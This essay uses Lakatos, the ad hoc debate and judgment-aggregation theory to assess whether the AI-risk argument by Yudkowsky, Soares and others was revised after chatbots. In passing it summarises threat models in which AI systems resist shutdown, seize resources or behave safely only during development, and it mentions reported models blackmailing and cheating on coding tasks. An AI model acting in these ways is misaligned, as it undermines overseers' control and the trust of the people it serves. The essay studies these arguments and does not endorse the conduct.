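# How to judge revisions of the AI risk argument when no single text states it

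## Why judging a revised argument requires a record of the earlier one

Since the 2000s, some researchers and philosophers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. They argue that developers may build AI systems that pursue goals very effectively, and that these goals may differ from human ones because it is hard to make them match. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so such a system has reason to gather resources and to resist people who want to switch it off. If it is capable enough, it could prevail over them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini add reasons why anyone would deploy such a system. Companies and governments compete, some people will not believe in the danger, and a system might look safe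 during development and become dangerous afterwards. They advise readers to take the argument as aiming at plausibility, well short of proof.

Many of the best-known statements of the AI risk argument date from before late 2022, when chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. Defenders have since explained how the argument fits the evidence from these models, and critics reply that the defenders changed the argument to make it fit. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bring this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long made the case for AI risk. They write that whenever evidence seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the two men answer that it was compatible with the evidence all along. Yudkowsky and Soares may be reinterpreting their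 old claims, or the old claims may have been vague enough to fit anything. This distinction matters a great deal for judging a revision, because only a definite claim can be revised, but Barnett and colleagues think it makes no difference. Finding out which happened requires going back to the earlier texts.

Here, a revision is a change, made after new evidence appears, in what an argument asserts or in which of its premises are said to matter. A revision is anticipated if dated texts from before the evidence already assert its content. It is ad hoc if someone introduced it afterwards only to save the argument, with no independent support. Many revisions are neither, because they were introduced after the evidence but have support that doesn't depend on it.

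### Core claims and auxiliary hypotheses

Scientists constantly revise their theories, usually without criticism, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to describe how they do it and when they should stop. His *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) divides a research programme into a hard core, which its proponents have decided not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust. The core alone seldom yields a prediction. Newton's laws, for example, predict what will appear in the night sky only when combined with assumptions about the planets' positions and masses (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). In general, the core (H) and the auxiliaries (A) together imply a predicted observation (O). If O fails to appear, at least one of H and A is false, but logic alone does not determine which to drop.

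Lakatos illustrated this with an invented case. A planet strays from its calculated orbit, and a Newtonian supposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on it. When no telescope finds the small planet, he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he suspects the theory behind the satellite's instruments. He keeps Newton's laws throughout. Each new supposition gave astronomers something further to look for, and Lakatos thought that a programme that goes on like this is good science if it finds what it looks for at least now and then.

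The AI risk argument divides in much the same way. The claim that very capable systems could have goals unlike ours, and could defeat us, looks core. The explanation of why their goals would differ looks auxiliary, and the literature that Bales and colleagues survey contains several. An old one is the story of King Midas, in which a wish is granted to the letter and leads to a disaster the wisher never thought to exclude. Another comes from reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a system according to a reward signal. Designers may reward the wrong thing, as with a system that was meant to win a boat race in a video game and instead steered in circles collecting points. Or the reward may be right, but the system may still learn a goal that suits only the situations it met in training. Researchers trained one system to gather apples and avoid monsters; it learned to pick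 up shields, and kept doing so in places where there were no monsters.

Suppose a writer once relied on Midas and now relies on the shields. She may have improved an auxiliary assumption, or she may have lost a premise the argument depended on and found a substitute. Which of these happened depends on what role Midas played in the original argument.

Lakatos's scheme does not settle that, because he defines the core as whatever a research programme's proponents decide to treat as beyond refutation. A critic who sorts somebody else's argument into core and belt, as in the last two paragraphs, is guessing at a decision that its proponents may have made differently from one another or never made at all.

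### When a change is ad hoc

In ordinary English, an ad hoc hypothesis is one introduced to deal with a specific problem, and there is nothing wrong with that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper, whose ideas Lakatos developed, called a hypothesis ad hoc if it also could not be tested independently of that problem.

The discovery of Neptune shows what the condition adds. *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (Worrall 2003) starts from Newton's theory, T, and an auxiliary assumption, A, that there are seven planets, with Uranus the outermost. Uranus did not move as T and A together predicted. Adams and Leverrier kept T and replaced A with A′, which adds an eighth planet beyond Uranus. They made the change purely to repair the misfit, so it was ad hoc in the everyday sense. But T and A′ together also predicted a planet that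 astronomers could look for, and roughly what its mass and orbit would be. Worrall contrasts this with the epicycle that ancient astronomers added to the orbit of Mars to reproduce the planet's occasional backward motion. As the story usually goes, the epicycle does reproduce that motion but makes no further predictions to test.

Elie Zahar, a philosopher in Lakatos's circle, distinguished three ways for a hypothesis to be ad hoc, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A hypothesis is ad hoc if it has no new consequences compared with its predecessor, if none of its new consequences have been verified, or if it comes from changing the auxiliary hypotheses in a way foreign to the spirit of the research programme. Lakatos similarly called a series of theories progressive when each has more content than the one before and some of the extra content turns out to be right. All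 of these tests compare a theory with its predecessor, so someone who has only the later version of an argument cannot apply them.

The comparison is also more demanding than it sounds. A natural idea is to measure a theory's content by the set of everything that follows from it, written C(T), and to say that a revision adds content when the old set lies wholly inside the new one:

C(T & A) ⊂ C(T & A′)

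Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1976 that a change like the one that led to Neptune can never preserve all the old claims. The new claim A′ contradicts the old claim A, so the new set, if it is consistent, cannot contain A. Even an exemplary revision therefore removes some claims while adding others. Worrall accepts this result and looks for a better measure. When he compares Newton with Galileo, he asks whether Newton's theory entails a close substitute for Galileo's law of falling bodies, one that no measurement of a falling body could distinguish from the original. It does, although the original law does not strictly follow. To judge whether a revision made a disputed argument richer or poorer, one needs a list of the claims it removed, and those claims appear only in the old version.

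An ad hoc revision can still be true. Physicists once had grounds to regard Pauli's neutrino as an ad hoc fix, but experimenters later detected it.

### Which evidence counts as new

A revised argument gains most when it gets something right that its author did not build into it. Popper and Lakatos first took this to be a question of time. A fact has temporal novelty for a hypothesis if nobody knew the fact when the hypothesis was proposed. On that test, Einstein gets no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about, and many philosophers found this absurd. In 1973 Zahar proposed asking instead whether the theorist had used the fact to construct the theory. If not, the fact has use-novelty, however old it is. On Zahar's account, Einstein was not trying to explain Mercury's orbit, so the anomaly counts in his favour. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts*,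 credits John Worrall with the short form of the rule, which is that a fact used to build a theory cannot be used again to support it.

In the AI case, the two tests can give different results. Suppose a writer in 2023 proposes a hypothesis about how trained systems acquire goals, and it fits what chatbots did in 2022. The chatbots' behaviour was already known, so it has no temporal novelty. It may still have use-novelty if the writer reached the hypothesis from older considerations and would have reached it without the chatbots. A reader of the 2023 text alone does not know when someone first asserted the hypothesis, which the test of time requires, or what it was built from, which the test of use requires.

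The philosopher Patrick Maher gave a thought experiment that shows why this matters. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 come out as written. Both have stated the same theory, T, and the same evidence, E, agrees with it. Most people would trust the second person's hundredth prediction far more, since 99 correct calls suggest that she has some reliable method. If O stands for "E went into the construction of T", then

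P(T | E & not-O) > P(T | E & O)

The two sides in a dispute over revisions often agree about T and E but disagree about O, which is a fact about the past.

Which facts a scientist started from can be very hard to establish. Carrier's example is Lavoisier's oxygen theory, for which historians have proposed at least half a dozen starting points, including the disappearance of diamonds under strong heat, the bubbling of gases out of metal ores, a general theory of the states of matter, and the weight that metals gain when they burn. Each account changes which facts support the theory. If Lavoisier began from the release of gas, the gas given off by heated metal compounds cannot count as support, but the gain in weight can. If he began from the gain in weight, the reverse is true. One of the historians Carrier cites concludes that we will never know exactly. Alan Musgrave drew the harsher lesson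 that, on Zahar's test, two scientists with the same theory could deserve different amounts of credit because of their biographies.

A more basic objection is that none of this history bears on whether a theory is true. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress only the ignorant. Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the rule that facts used to construct a theory lend it no support. If you draw many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and estimate the share of black tickets from the draws, the estimate comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. So a defender who rebuilt the AI risk argument in 2023 around what chatbots do could still have a sound argument. I don't think this makes the record useless, though. John Maynard Keynes, who made a similar point, held that an early hypothesis tends to be better supported only because its author usually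 had some other ground for proposing it. For a revised argument, we then need to ask whether there was any such ground apart from the evidence that caused trouble for the earlier version, and the earlier texts are the obvious place to look.

### A theory in one paper and a theory in hundreds of texts

In an anonymous paper of 1815, William Prout claimed, according to Lakatos, that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded from careful measurements that the idea had no foundation. Chlorine's atomic weight, for example, was measured at 35.5. Prout's defenders blamed impure samples and imperfect methods, and in 1886 William Crookes suggested that some measured weights were averages over a mixture. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school explained the fractional weights as the result of mixtures of elements that physical methods could separate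 but chemical methods could not. This explanation required changing the definition of "pure element". Anyone can compare each of these revisions with the 1815 paper and see what changed.

Readers can also use a record of the earlier argument to catch mistakes about it. Lakatos wrote in 1968 that Prout knew of many exceptions to his hypothesis and attributed them to impurities, which would mean Prout had anticipated the later defence. In the longer 1970 version of his paper, Lakatos conceded in a footnote that he had tidied the history. Prout had in fact denied that there were any exceptions and gave chlorine a weight of exactly 36, so it was later chemists who added the appeal to impurities. Their appeal was still not ad hoc, because it led them to test it by purifying their samples.

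Lakatos thought that serious criticism of any theory has to start by reconstructing its logical structure, and this applies even to a theory stated in one paper. He observed that Prout's claim and Stas's result, in their usual wording, did not contradict each other until someone spelled out that chlorine was a pure element. With AI risk, the critic has to assemble the text before reconstructing the argument. Barnett and colleagues complain that no single text unifies the field. The survey by Bales and colleagues gives their complaint some support, since it cites six works by four authors for one sentence stating the central worry.

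| Text | Date | Author | Intended readers | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on the blog Overcoming Bias, later moved to the forum LessWrong | 2007–2008 | Yudkowsky | Blog readers interested in reasoning and AI | None beyond readers' comments |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford | Academics and general readers | Academic publisher (Oxford University Press) |
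| MIRI's technical agendas | 2014–2016 | Soares, Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers | Computer scientists and mathematicians | Mostly MIRI's own technical reports |
| MIRI talks | Chiefly 2016–2017 | Yudkowsky, Soares | University and company audiences | None |
| AI pages on Arbital, an explanatory website | Chiefly 2015–2017 | Mostly Yudkowsky | People studying the problem | None; writers could edit pages later |
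| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | 2021 | Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher | The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, then the public | Written reviews by invited readers, made public |
| *AGI Ruin* | June 2022 | Yudkowsky | LessWrong and Alignment Forum readers | None beyond readers' comments |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | General readers | Commercial publisher |

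Carlsmith's report is the easiest of these to compare later arguments against. He numbers his premises, gives each a probability, and added a dated note when he changed his mind. His estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 rose from about 5% in April 2021 to above 10% by May 2022. But he was not at MIRI, and his premises are his own. The Arbital pages are closer to an encyclopedia of Yudkowsky's views, but a sentence may have been written on a different date from the one shown on its page.

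Barnett and colleagues say that the 2025 book is the closest thing to a canonical text, meaning a statement that the argument's proponents accept as authoritative. But it appeared nearly three years after the chatbots, so a comparison of the old and new arguments can use it only as a statement of the new one.

So anyone who wants the old version has to reconstruct it, which means deciding four things about each claim. The first is whose claim it was, because the authors in the table did not speak for one another, and one may have rejected a premise that another needed. The second is which passage states it, when the same writer worded the point differently over fifteen years. The third is what the passage meant to its original readers, because a parable on a blog and a definition in a technical report can share a sentence and assert different things. The fourth is how central the claim was,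 because even a sincere, clear and securely dated claim can be an aside that the argument never needed.

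## Whose argument it is: a person, an institute or a community

Critics of the AI risk argument often say that "they" changed it, which can be true in several unrelated ways. A writer may have given up a claim she used to make. New writers may have added their own arguments while the older ones kept theirs. Or the same writers may hold all their old beliefs but now emphasize a different part of them. In each case, a reader who compares a 2014 text with one from 2023 sees what looks like a new argument for an old conclusion, and needs to know who made each claim and when to tell the cases apart.

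### A dispute about a field that changed its reasons

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, counts at least six arguments, any of which a person could believe without the others. Ngo had thought of people's reasons for worrying about AI as facets of one idea until he noticed, at a conference at the start of 2019, how much the attendees' reasons varied. The oldest argument, which he credits to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, is that a superintelligent system will act as if it were maximising a utility function (a mathematical measure of how good outcomes are), that nobody can write one that captures what humans value, and that the system will grow too powerful too quickly for anyone to correct it. Another, which he takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, is that even without a sudden jump in capability, AI systems that roughly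 replicate human behaviour will come to dominate the economy, competition will ruin anyone who slows down to make theirs safer, and people will eventually lose the ability to understand the systems' decisions.

Ngo found the variety a little worrying. He wrote that it is a warning sign of motivated cognition, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe, when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change. But he added that someone who feared nuclear weapons before they existed might have thought of deliberate use, accidents, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability, and the overall fear would have been reasonable even if some of the reasons were silly.

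Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions since the early days, objected in the comments that Ngo's original sentence, which referred to "your conclusions" and "your reasons", was unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who had been there from the start. He said that many of the supposedly newer arguments had come up early, but that perhaps nobody had written them up clearly. Ngo apologised and reworded the sentence to be about a field. This changes the accusation a great deal, because a person who keeps changing her reasons but never her conclusion may well be rationalising, while a field can show the same pattern when everyone in it is reasoning honestly, since it consists of different people at different times.

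Wei Dai made the objection, but Ngo then listed possible explanations for the shifts he saw. He thought that researchers now worried less about AI systems that improve themselves and more about what happens when hardware scales up, that more of them expected gradual progress, and that critics had seriously challenged the claim that advanced systems will be maximisers. He suggested that newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and worked out others, or that some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. It was also possible that readers had misinterpreted the proponents, or that the proponents had overemphasised some of their beliefs, and that only the emphasis had changed. He doubted that any one of these explained most of the shifts.

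But a misunderstanding is different from a change of emphasis. If readers misunderstood the proponents, the argument itself never changed. If the proponents stressed a different premise after some piece of evidence appeared, they revised the argument, because they changed which premises they said mattered. Another commenter, Vaniver, described such a change. Successes in narrow AI had made it more believable that engineers could build a dangerous system directly from its components, so proponents no longer needed to suppose that a simpler system would do most of the work of building it.

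The two men also disagreed for a while about what the shifts were evidence of. Ngo thought that people changing their minds, and newcomers rejecting the old arguments, were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Wei Dai answered that an important field would have some of both anyway. Ngo said he had found more of both than he expected, which had perhaps lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Wei Dai agreed that this made sense. The same shifts would not be evidence for someone who already knew how much people in the field had disagreed with one another.

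Ngo later added a note saying that his views had changed. He now sees four of his lines of argument as facets of one, and he no longer really thinks of another, about whether any human can be trusted with absolute power, as an AI safety problem. A reader who used Ngo's lists to count the field's arguments would conclude that their number had fallen from six to about three, when only one person's classification had changed.

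### A majority view that contradicts itself

Counting how many members accept each claim can fail as a way to find out what a group thinks. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2004) give a precise account of one such failure, the "discursive dilemma", in which people who each hold consistent views produce an inconsistent set of views when they vote on connected claims one at a time. The problem first drew attention in legal theory, as a puzzle about courts.

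Let P be "capability will jump abruptly", let P→Q be "an abrupt jump makes catastrophe likely", and let Q be "catastrophe is likely". Three authors judge them as follows:

| | P | P→Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Author B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Author C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A accepts the whole argument. B expects a jump but thinks people would cope with it. C agrees that a jump would be catastrophic, but doesn't expect one and sees no other route to catastrophe. Each of them is consistent, yet two of the three accept that there will be a jump (P), two accept that a jump would lead to catastrophe (P→Q), and two reject the conclusion that there will be a catastrophe (Q). A critic who accurately reports the majority's view of each claim will therefore describe a community that contradicts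 itself.

Changing how the views are counted won't fix this in general. List and Pettit (2002) proved that, for claims connected like these, no procedure for combining judgments can meet all of the following modest conditions. The procedure must work for any combination of consistent individual views and give everyone's view equal weight. It must settle each claim only by what people think of that claim, using the same rule for every claim. Its results must always be complete and consistent.

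A critic can avoid the problem by counting votes only on the premises and deducing the conclusion from them, but this commits the group to Q although two of its three members reject it. People do something similar when they assemble "the AI risk argument" from the premises they have seen most often. If an argument needs three premises, this method can produce a conclusion that nobody believes. If A, B and C each reject a different premise, and therefore the conclusion, each premise still has a majority of two to one.

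List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting avoids the paradox if people can line up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. A, B and C can't do this. Each of them is alone on one claim (A on Q, B on P→Q, C on P), so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two. Voting would work if author D replaced B. D agrees with C about P and P→Q but accepts Q because she expects a catastrophe without any jump. The order A, D, C meets List's condition, and the majority's views are those of D, who stands in the middle.

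D could use the argument that Ngo takes from Christiano. C has counterparts too. The Alignment Newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises conversations with four researchers who were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments, thought abrupt jumps relatively unlikely, and were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". A critic can't cite these four as evidence that AI safety researchers have retreated from Yudkowsky's position without first showing that the four once held it.

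### A changed field in which nobody changed their mind

Suppose that in 2014 a field has three authors, who all accept a premise P, that P implies Q, and the conclusion Q. By 2023 six more have joined, who reject P but accept Q because they expect people to lose control of AI gradually. The original three haven't changed their argument. Support for P has fallen from three of three authors to three of nine, while everyone still accepts Q. Anyone who compares a typical text from each year will report that the field dropped its premise and kept its conclusion, which is true of the field even though none of its nine members did so.

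This doesn't remove all suspicion of the field. People who reject Q have little reason to join a field devoted to preventing catastrophe, so most of its members may continue to believe Q whatever happens to the arguments for it. The newcomers in Ngo's first explanation joined because of the old arguments and stayed after rejecting them. It is fair to ask them why they stayed, but it makes no sense to ask the original three why they abandoned P.

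A claim that a community has changed its mind is easier to check when it names authors or posts. In another online exchange, a commenter claimed that in the last few years many people on LessWrong had rejected two old assumptions, that an AI would maximise a utility function and that its first priority would be to increase its own intelligence. Another reader asked which posts or authors he had in mind. One of the commenter's examples was a post by Christiano from 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. So part of the supposed shift was a long-standing disagreement.

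### The Mechanize essay

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the 2025 essay introduced above, begins with critics who tell the three founders of the company Mechanize that their work will destroy the world. Since these critics have no single text, Barnett and colleagues turn to Yudkowsky as the community's central figure, and then to the book that he and Soares had just published. This is a sensible way to find a definite argument to answer, but each step leaves out some of what the critics may believe. A refutation of the book applies to the original critics only to the extent that they rely on its arguments.

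In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want from what its developers train it to do, much as nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They therefore expect trained behaviour to follow the training data much more closely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay objected that training acts on all those parameters through a simple rule short enough to fit in a genome.

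Yudkowsky and Soares also list six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including one model blackmailing, another cheating on coding tasks, and a chatbot calling itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human.

The charge about the past is much less specific. It is that Yudkowsky and Soares consistently claim their theories fitted the new evidence all along. Barnett and colleagues allow for only two explanations for this, reinterpretation and vagueness, but there are several others.

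One possibility is that a claim was definite and the evidence never contradicted it. Someone who said in 2010 that a system far more capable than humans would pursue goals unlike ours made a fairly clear claim, and a chatbot's good behaviour doesn't refute it. Barnett and colleagues answer that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is functionally unfalsifiable. I think that is a fair complaint about how hard the claim is to test, but it doesn't show that anybody reinterpreted the claim.

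Another is that the two men were wrong about something and MIRI admitted it. Matthew Barnett, one of the essay's three authors, had recorded an example two years earlier in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post about whether MIRI people once thought it would be hard to specify human values. A footnote there quotes a MIRI member who concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early, and calls this an update to some of their models of AI. It is a single concession, mostly about timing, and a colleague made it on Yudkowsky's behalf. Still, it is hard to reconcile with "consistently". It also concerns something the two men failed to predict, which Barnett and colleagues hold against them as well. Such a failure is a weakness in a forecaster, but it is different from predicting that good language models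 would not arrive.

The refuted claim may also never have belonged to Yudkowsky or Soares. A critic may have taken it from another author or from a common misreading. Yudkowsky and Soares have made many claims over the years. If some have failed, some have survived and some were too vague to test, no single verdict on "their theory" will be right.

The essay also contains a tension. Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that the book's theory would most naturally predict such plots. They count this against the theory, but if an observation counts against a theory, the theory doesn't fit every possible observation. The charge makes more sense as a complaint about conduct, that the theory does make predictions when read naturally and its authors disown them when they fail. Showing this would take a dated prediction and a later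 denial by the same person, and Barnett and colleagues don't give such a pair.

### What the 2025 book can be a canon for

Only an argument's proponents can make a text canonical, so critics can't do it by choosing to review a book. Critics can hold Yudkowsky and Soares to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a statement of what they thought in September 2025. Even for these two, it is unclear which texts count as canonical, because the book has a long online supplement. Barnett and colleagues took the six kinds of misbehaviour from there. A MIRI employee who defended the book on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 also referred critics to the supplement for an answer to the objection that AI systems trained on human writing absorb human values. Anyone claiming that Yudkowsky and Soares have no reply to an objection should check both the book and the supplement.

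The book is a good guide to what MIRI as a whole concludes, but a worse guide to why. The same employee said that he endorsed the book's position and that it was his own. But in *Max Harms's Shortform*, the MIRI researcher Max Harms responded to a review by the philosopher Will MacAskill and agreed that the analogy with evolution is imperfect and of limited value, though useful in some ways. Barnett and colleagues treat that analogy as the main support for the book's central thesis. If they have refuted it, they have weakened the book's argument more than Harms's.

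The book can't stand for everyone who worries about AI, and commenters on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued about what follows from that. One, Tristan, found the overall argument fairly convincing but thought the book presented it weakly. Tristan said that if no single text exists, critics can read several and answer the best version, as academics normally do. In Tristan's view, the argument doesn't need AI preferences to be alien. In the version Tristan remembered from *Superintelligence*, a superintelligent system would be disastrous if it optimised for anything that didn't fully capture what humans collectively want.

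Another commenter, Yarrow, replied that strengthening somebody's view can easily become creating a new one that only looks similar. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI preferences will be alien, so an argument without that claim is no longer theirs. But Yarrow accepted that refuting them doesn't refute the whole community. This seems right to me. Tristan's advice suits a critic who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, and Yarrow's is better for judging whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

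Yarrow also doubted that anyone needs to read the older texts, because scholars who compare versions of an argument in Aristotle don't usually do so for living, lesser-known writers, and a reviewer can reasonably assume that the newest book states the argument best. That assumption is enough for judging the argument as it stands today, but not for finding out whether it has changed. According to Yarrow, MacAskill and Clara Collier both complained in their reviews that the book differs too little from earlier versions of the argument. If they are right, the book is a better guide to the old argument than its date suggests, but only someone who has read the older texts can tell.

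### Defending one author with another author's claim

Defenders can exploit the same confusion. Suppose a critic attacks author A for saying that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and a defender replies that the real claim is author D's, that advanced AI will be hard to make safe. D's claim may well be true, but the critic never denied it, and the defender hasn't defended A's. Since A's claim implies D's but not the other way round, evidence against A's may not weaken D's, and support for D's does little to support A's.

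A person commits the "motte-and-bailey" fallacy when she advances a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. In a group, nobody has to retreat, because one member can always make the bold claim and another the modest one. Neither is inconsistent, but the critic still never gets an answer.

*A response to Matthews on AI risk* shows how easy it is to mix up who is making an argument. Matthews had criticised reasoning that rests on minute probabilities of success, and had argued that anyone who wants to reduce existential risk must be able to tell such probabilities apart. The response asks whether he realises that MIRI had "thoroughly disendorsed" the approach years before. It also points out that a piece by Bostrom links to an earlier one by Yudkowsky, who had presented the idea as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. This is a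 good answer if Matthews was attributing the approach to MIRI. But if he meant people who want to reduce existential risk in general, it covers only one institute and its founder, and others may still reason in the way he criticised.

A critic explicitly accused the MIRI employee of a motte-and-bailey. The employee had said that Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently powerful system would be extremely hard to make safe. The critic pointed out that the book makes the much narrower claim that building such a system would very probably kill everyone. AI could be unsafe without killing everyone, or could gain power over people and then strike a deal with them. The employee answered that he believes both claims and that they don't conflict. He is right that they are compatible, but the critic had asked for a defence of the stronger one.

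A defender can reply with another author's argument when the critic has attacked the conclusion itself. If the critic says that catastrophe is unlikely because capability won't jump abruptly, the defender can answer with D's argument, which reaches the conclusion without assuming a jump. She should then say whether she is still defending A.

### Rules for speaking of a group

The evidence that a claim about the past needs depends on its grammatical subject.

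| What someone says | What they need to show |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky revised his claim | Two dated passages by Yudkowsky, one from before the evidence and one from after it, that differ on the point |
| MIRI revised its position | Two documents issued in MIRI's name, or statements by people with authority to speak for it |
| MIRI people revised their views | The people's names, with an earlier and a later passage for each |
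| The field's case changed | Who counts as the field at each date, and roughly how many held the premise; this says nothing about any one person |

Barnett's 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, handles this better than most. Its title refers to an argument and its text to "MIRI people", but Barnett says at once that he means Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger. In the first footnote, he recognises that they are three separate individuals with their own nuanced views. He groups them because each has expressed broadly similar views on this topic, and because he has seen each of them discuss how language models should change estimates of the difficulty of alignment. He also offers to correct his summary if they object to it.

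Barnett names the people, limits the grouping to one topic and gives his grounds for it. The weakness is that the footnote is about people who agreed with one another in discussions of language models, whereas his conclusion is about what "MIRI people used to think". Three people who give the same answer in 2023 may have believed different things in 2016. Barnett partly makes up for this by citing older texts separately, including a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky and a 2017 talk by Soares. A reader should check that each man's own passages support what Barnett says about him.

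People inside an organisation need to be just as careful. The MIRI employee began by saying that he doesn't understand everything Yudkowsky understands and can't authoritatively represent him, Soares or MIRI's other senior researchers. He gave the account that followed as his own understanding, so it is evidence of how a colleague reads Yudkowsky. But later in the same comment he said that the choice between two kinds of AI was never decisive for Yudkowsky "or the MIRI view", and in a later comment he mentioned things "we have been saying for years". He didn't repeat the disclaimer either time, so anyone who quotes these statements should include it.

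"We" can mislead even when the writer means it kindly. One reader of Barnett's post wrote that "we" had updated between about 2007 and 2023. He said he chose the word partly because he thought the change was general and partly to make people less defensive. "We" is friendlier than "MIRI", but it attributes a change of mind to everybody, including people who say they never changed theirs. He could have written that he had changed his own mind, then named the others he thought had done the same.

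## What one matching passage proves when thousands of texts can be searched

Critics need an earlier passage to show that Yudkowsky revised a claim, and defenders need one to show that he anticipated the revision. With this many texts to search, each side can usually find something. The Effective Altruism Forum alone lists 585 comments by Bensinger, who is only one of the three MIRI people in dispute and also writes on other sites.

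Some passages will seem to state a claim only by accident, because the author was joking, speaking loosely or discussing another question. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett quotes a forum comment that Yudkowsky wrote in 2010. Someone had said that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and that he would have to try to remember the line. A critic can read this as a blunder, because machines now understand English and don't control the Earth, while a defender can read it as a forecast that superintelligence will follow soon after language, which may yet come true.

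### How often a search succeeds by accident

Suppose that each of n independent texts contains an accidental match with probability p. One text lacks such a match with probability 1 − p, and all n lack one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a search finds at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p, the chance that a given text contains a matching passage, for the AI risk literature, so the numbers here and below are illustrative. If p is 1% and there are 500 texts, the chance of at least one match is 99.3%. A critic looking for a blunder would almost always find one, even if the author never held the belief in question. A defender looking for a passage that anticipates a later revision would be equally likely to find one. If the two searches are independent, the chance that both people find a quotation is 98.7%.

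The likelihood ratio measures how much finding a match should change a reader's mind. It is the probability of finding a match if the author held the belief, divided by the probability of finding one if he didn't. With 500 texts, the second probability is 0.993, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.993, or about 1.007. A reader who thought it 50% likely that the author held the belief should raise that to at most 50.2%.

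Now suppose the critic names ten central texts before looking at any of them. The chance of an accidental match falls to 9.6%. If a real belief has a 90% chance of appearing in at least one of them, the likelihood ratio is about 9, and the reader should move from 50% to about 90%. The same passage found in the large search is weak evidence, because many other passages could have taken its place.

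So n should be the number of texts that would have served the searcher equally well, which may be more or fewer than the number he read. Barnett's post relies mainly on talks, papers and technical agendas. He didn't name them in advance, but MIRI has few texts of that standing, so he wasn't choosing among thousands. If thirty would have served him equally well, the chance of an accidental match is 26%, and the likelihood ratio is just under 4 at most. The 2010 comment comes from a far larger pool. A vague target also adds chances for a match. If a critic would accept any of five mistakes as the blunder, a hundred texts give him five hundred chances.

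A large search can still produce strong evidence if the passage is specific enough. Suppose only one text in ten thousand would contain a passage that explicit by accident. Then a search of 500 texts would find an accidental match only 4.9% of the time, and the likelihood ratio could reach about 20. A passage that names the claim and gives a reason for it could be that specific, but two words of agreement with somebody else's sentence are not.

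Barnett and Bensinger argued about this comment. Barnett offered it as "some support" for the view that Yudkowsky expected AI systems to understand human concepts only around the time they became superintelligent, and added that the comment was at least consistent with that view. Bensinger objected that every off-topic remark Yudkowsky ever made is consistent with it. He was right about the logic. A remark is consistent with a belief if someone who held the belief could have made it, but it supports the belief only if such a person was more likely to make it than someone who didn't. But Barnett had made only a modest claim for the comment, and he thought the quotations in his post were much stronger evidence.

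Readers usually see the quotations but not the search. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a post about objections to MIRI's early plans, discloses that its author moved it back into draft to look for more evidence supporting its claims. Looking for evidence after making a claim is fine, and the evidence may be good. But to judge it, a reader would also want to know how many texts the author went through and whether any of them contained evidence against the claims.

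### Texts that copy one another

The formula assumes independent texts, but authors reuse their own paragraphs, turn talks into papers and post the same essay on two forums. For example, one 2023 survey of alignment research appears twice in the list of posts that link to Barnett's, once for each forum it was posted on.

Suppose the 500 texts are 50 different texts, each appearing ten times. There are then only 50 separate chances for an accidental match, so the probability of at least one falls from 99.3% to 39.5%. A single match is therefore somewhat better evidence than it would be if all 500 texts were independent.

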